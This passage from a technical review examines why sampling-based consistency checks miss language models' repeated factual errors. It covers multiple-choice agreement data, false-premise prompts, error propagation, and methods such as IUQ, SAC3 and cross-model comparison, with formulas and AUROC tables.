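Multiple-choice questions provide the clearest measurements. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results. That option was wrong in 48% of those cases (95% interval,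 40% to 56%). The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate on the same questions but repeated the same answer less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

The 48% figure probably overstates the problem for biographies. Wrong answers coincide easily when there are only four options, whereas an invented medal could be given any of thousands of names. Some of the agreement was also on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content for only 56% of the questions.

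A model can also repeat an error even when it has the right information, which contradicts the first premise. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected short questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again with a different introduction, such as one in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of the wrong ones had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Of the three measures the researchers tested as error filters, the one based on the diversity of sampled answers let through the most errors.

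Simhi and colleagues chose their introductions to provoke mistakes, so their percentages don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use. They also excluded misconceptions, where the model never gives the right answer, so those errors are in addition to the ones they counted.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that repeated errors remain as frequent, or become more frequent, as models grow. In the tests by Simhi and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave wrong answers with the same certainty as a 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more. If larger models mainly make fewer of the errors that vary from sample to sample, sampling will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

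### A false premise in the prompt

Sampling can't expose a mistake in the user's prompt if every response repeats it. For example, if a user asks for an account of Tornquist's student years in Oslo, every response may place Tornquist there. The Oslo claim would then score 5/5, even if the model would have named a different city had the prompt not mentioned Oslo.

*Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 77 requests for biographies under false names. Some names combined parts of real ones ("Donald Robinette Biden Jr."), some changed a few letters ("Albert Einstan") and a few belonged to fictional characters. Each model answered each request five times. A model's five answers to a request tended to be all right or all wrong, with a refusal counted as right. A user who compared the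 five answers would therefore often get no warning that the person didn't exist.

Five biographies of an invented person could give five different birthplaces, and each birthplace would get a low consistency score. But a model that interprets "Einstan" as Einstein can repeat the facts of Einstein's life every time. The study didn't measure agreement between claims, so it doesn't show which pattern is more common.

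Its own scoring method uses token probabilities and a search of Wikidata. If an answer accepts the false name and the search finds no matching person, the method treats a high probability as a sign of error rather than correctness. The method's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.16 higher than the best alternative's on three of the models and 0.08 lower on the fourth. The search probably accounts for much of the gain, since it checks an outside source before the method calculates a score.

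### True claims with little agreement

The cello claim breaks the third premise, because leaving a detail out of a short biography is a choice of content. Other true claims score low because the model's answers contradict each other. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT answered a question about a US senator correctly at temperature zero but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature. Simhi and colleagues also found many correct answers with low certainty, although the model had answered the same questions correctly every time under the plain prompt.

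The Tornquist case still needs a direct question about the musical instrument, which would show whether the model consistently says the cello. In the senator case, a direct question has already produced conflicting answers, so the low score is a reasonable warning even though the original answer happens to be true.

### Mistakes that shape the rest of an answer

Each claim a model writes depends partly on its earlier claims, so one mistake can lead to others. Amit and colleagues tested this with the DNA task in their SALT benchmark, in which a model writes the complement of a sequence letter by letter. Each correct letter depends only on the matching letter in the prompt, so an early mistake doesn't change what the later letters should be.

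Researchers edited the models' partial answers, changing some right letters to wrong ones or the reverse, and had the models write the next letter again. Adding errors lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting errors raised it by 12 points. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. Longer answers were also less accurate for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes, but nearly all of that effect had appeared by about the 67th letter.

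The effect could be larger in a biography, where later claims do depend on earlier ones. Once a model has called someone an architect, buildings and architecture prizes are natural things to mention next. The DNA experiment doesn't test this, and a model may copy a pattern of wrong letters for reasons that don't apply to facts.

The invented biography of the car designer Rory Byrne shows what happens to the consistency scores. *IUQ* gives the share of the five responses that support each claim, including the response that contains it:

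| False claims about Byrne | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Is an architect; promotes sustainable design; has influenced architects worldwide | 0.6 |
| Pioneered green building; was born in Dublin in 1950 | 0.4 |
| Founded a named firm; that firm's specialty; a tower; a development plan; two awards | 0.2 |

No other response supports the six claims in the last row, so consistency scoring flags them clearly. It does worse with the mistaken profession and the vague statements that follow from it. If all five responses had described an architect, those three claims could have scored 1.0, while the names of the firm and the awards might still have varied.

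### The limit that repeated errors set

Suppose a share *q* of the false claims are repeated errors with the same distribution of scores as true claims. Let *A* be the AUROC for true claims against the remaining false claims. A true claim outscores a repeated error only half the time, so

AUROC = (1 − *q*)*A* + 0.5*q*

With *A* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.4, the total is 0.77. A perfect ranking of the other claims (*A* = 1) would raise it only to 0.80. These values illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any model.

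Omitted truths lower the figure further. If a share *r* of the true claims score like ordinary false claims, the same reasoning gives

AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − *q* − *r*)(*A* − 0.5)

Adding *r* = 0.1 to the example reduces AUROC from 0.77 to about 0.73. The formula for random labelling errors has the same form, so a low AUROC can't show whether the model repeats its errors or the grader mislabels claims. To find out, someone would have to check the high-scoring claims labelled false and the low-scoring claims labelled true.

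Repeated errors also limit what a stricter threshold can achieve. Suppose 75 of 100 claims are true and 10 of the 25 false ones are repeated errors. Any threshold accepts the same share of the repeated errors as of the true claims. Even if it rejects all the other false claims, 10 out of every 85 accepted claims, or 12%, will be false.

Bouchard and colleagues' figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies give a rough upper limit on *q*. After the lower-scoring half of the claims was removed, about 45 of every 72 true claims (62%) and 5 of every 28 false ones remained. If repeated errors remained at the same rate as true claims, at most eight of the 28 false claims (29%) were repeated errors. Rounding and labelling errors could change this figure considerably.

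### Asking again in a fresh session

*IUQ* tries to catch errors that a model makes to fit what it has already written. It asks the model about each claim separately, without the original answer in view. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 for Byrne's profession this way, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. All three answers were wrong, but they cast doubt on the original claim.

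The method writes up to three questions for each claim and collects three answers to each. The same model then estimates, as a percentage, how far the answers contradict the claim and those before it. The faithfulness *F* of claim *c*ᵢ is one minus the average contradiction. For the architect claim, the contradictions were 0.5, 1 and 1, so *F* = 0.17. A weight then carries the effect of unfaithful claims forward:

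*W*(*c*ᵢ) = Σⱼ (1 − *F*(*c*ⱼ)) × exp(−λ(*i* − *j*)), where *j* runs from 1 to *i*

The constant λ determines how quickly the effect fades. The final formula for uncertainty is

*U*(*c*ᵢ) = *S*(*c*ᵢ) × *W*(*c*ᵢ)

where *S* is the share of responses that support the claim. The printed formula probably contains an error, because it makes uncertainty rise with agreement. The paper's explanation of the Byrne example instead describes low faithfulness as reducing the credit that a claim gets for agreement. Multiplying *S* by *F* would do this, lowering the architect claim's score from 0.60 to 0.10.

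Averaged over six models, *IUQ* reports these AUROCs:

| Score | Biographies | LongFact topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supporting responses | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Fresh questions, compared with later claims only | 0.846 | 0.731 |
| Fresh questions, compared with the claim and earlier ones (*IUQ*) | 0.864 | 0.740 |

*IUQ* beat the simple share for every model on both sets of prompts, so the gain is probably real, even though the models all wrote about the same people and topics. The gain is also larger than the usual benefit of sampling more than five responses.

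The explanation for the gain is less certain. On the four models used to test it, more than three quarters of the improvement remained when unfaithful claims had no effect on later ones, so most of the gain comes from the fresh questions. The middle row of the table is a control, meant to show that earlier claims matter more than later ones because a model invents facts to fit what it has already written. But the control also leaves out the claim being checked, so its lower AUROC could come from that omission rather than from the change of direction.

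The paper reports a 47% increase in tokens over the graph method of Jiang and colleagues. That comparison includes the tokens for labelling claims, which a user wouldn't need. Without them, the increase is about 81%.

Asking again in a new session can't reveal an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. If it has learned the false claim that Tornquist studied in Oslo, it will repeat that claim each time.

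### Rephrasing the question

Some wrong answers depend on the wording of the question. In another example from Zhang, Li and colleagues, ChatGPT repeatedly answered "Is 3691 a prime number?" incorrectly, claiming that 3691 was divisible by 7 and 13 or by 7 and 19. It answered correctly when the researchers asked "Is the number 3691 prime?"

The SAC3 method has the model write ten versions of a question and checks whether its answers to them agree with its original answer. It can also put the questions to a second model. Its developers tested it on short answers from GPT-3.5. In the first two datasets below, half of those answers are false. HotpotQA contains questions that require more than one fact. The table gives AUROCs, with the open-weight Guanaco 33B as the second model.

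| Answers compared | Prime numbers | Senators | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, same model | 0.659 | 0.561 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rephrased questions, same model | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Second model | Not given | Not given | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| All combined | Not given | Not given | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect results in the first two columns are hard to interpret because the correct answer was "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to every question about senators. If rephrasing made the model more likely to say "yes" about primes, the method would get a high AUROC even if the model could not distinguish primes from composites. Including composite numbers in the test would have ruled this out. The gains of about 0.07 in the last two columns are better evidence, because those questions have many possible answers.

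Later results also suggest that rephrasing catches some repeated errors but not all. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors that a Mistral model made on trivia questions under two introductions. Of the questions that produced such an error under either introduction, 28% did so under both, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Comparing the two sets of answers could therefore have exposed many of the errors that appeared under only one introduction.

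The errors in Ding's data were more persistent. Participants wrote their own prompts. For 50% of the GPQA questions, at least one participant got a consistently wrong answer from GPT-4.1, and for 28%, everyone who tried the question did. However, most questions had only two or three participants, and the question text stayed the same.

Changing how a question is presented can also make a model abandon a correct answer. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 46% to 39% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 50% to 29%, although the margins of error are wide with samples of 48 questions. A method that lowers a claim's score whenever a new wording changes the answer will therefore lower the scores of some true claims.

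### Asking another model

A second model can expose an error that the first model repeats however the question is worded. In the formula above, if it exposed half of the repeated errors, *q* would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and AUROC would rise from 0.77 to 0.86. This assumes that the second model doesn't lower the scores of true claims. A weaker model may well lower them, because it won't have learned some of the facts. When Zhang, Li and colleagues used small models to check answers about senators, the small models often declined to answer.

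Later studies support the idea that other models can help detect a model's errors. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten long-form tasks. They measured how much less similar answers were between models than within each model. Adding this gap to the uncertainty within a single model improved the ranking of answers, and the gap was most useful when a model repeated the same wrong answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a signal from a second model beat the first model's entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that four types of existing detector did poorly on repeated errors, and that a trained probe drawing on a second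 model helped.

The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three models from Anthropic on 46 GPQA questions:

| Second model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

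The excess for Opus could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 got about half of the questions wrong, so Sonnet would have backed roughly two fifths of those errors. All four models got six of the questions wrong, but these may not all be shared misconceptions. On one, all four chose the same option and the answer key listed another, so the key may be wrong.
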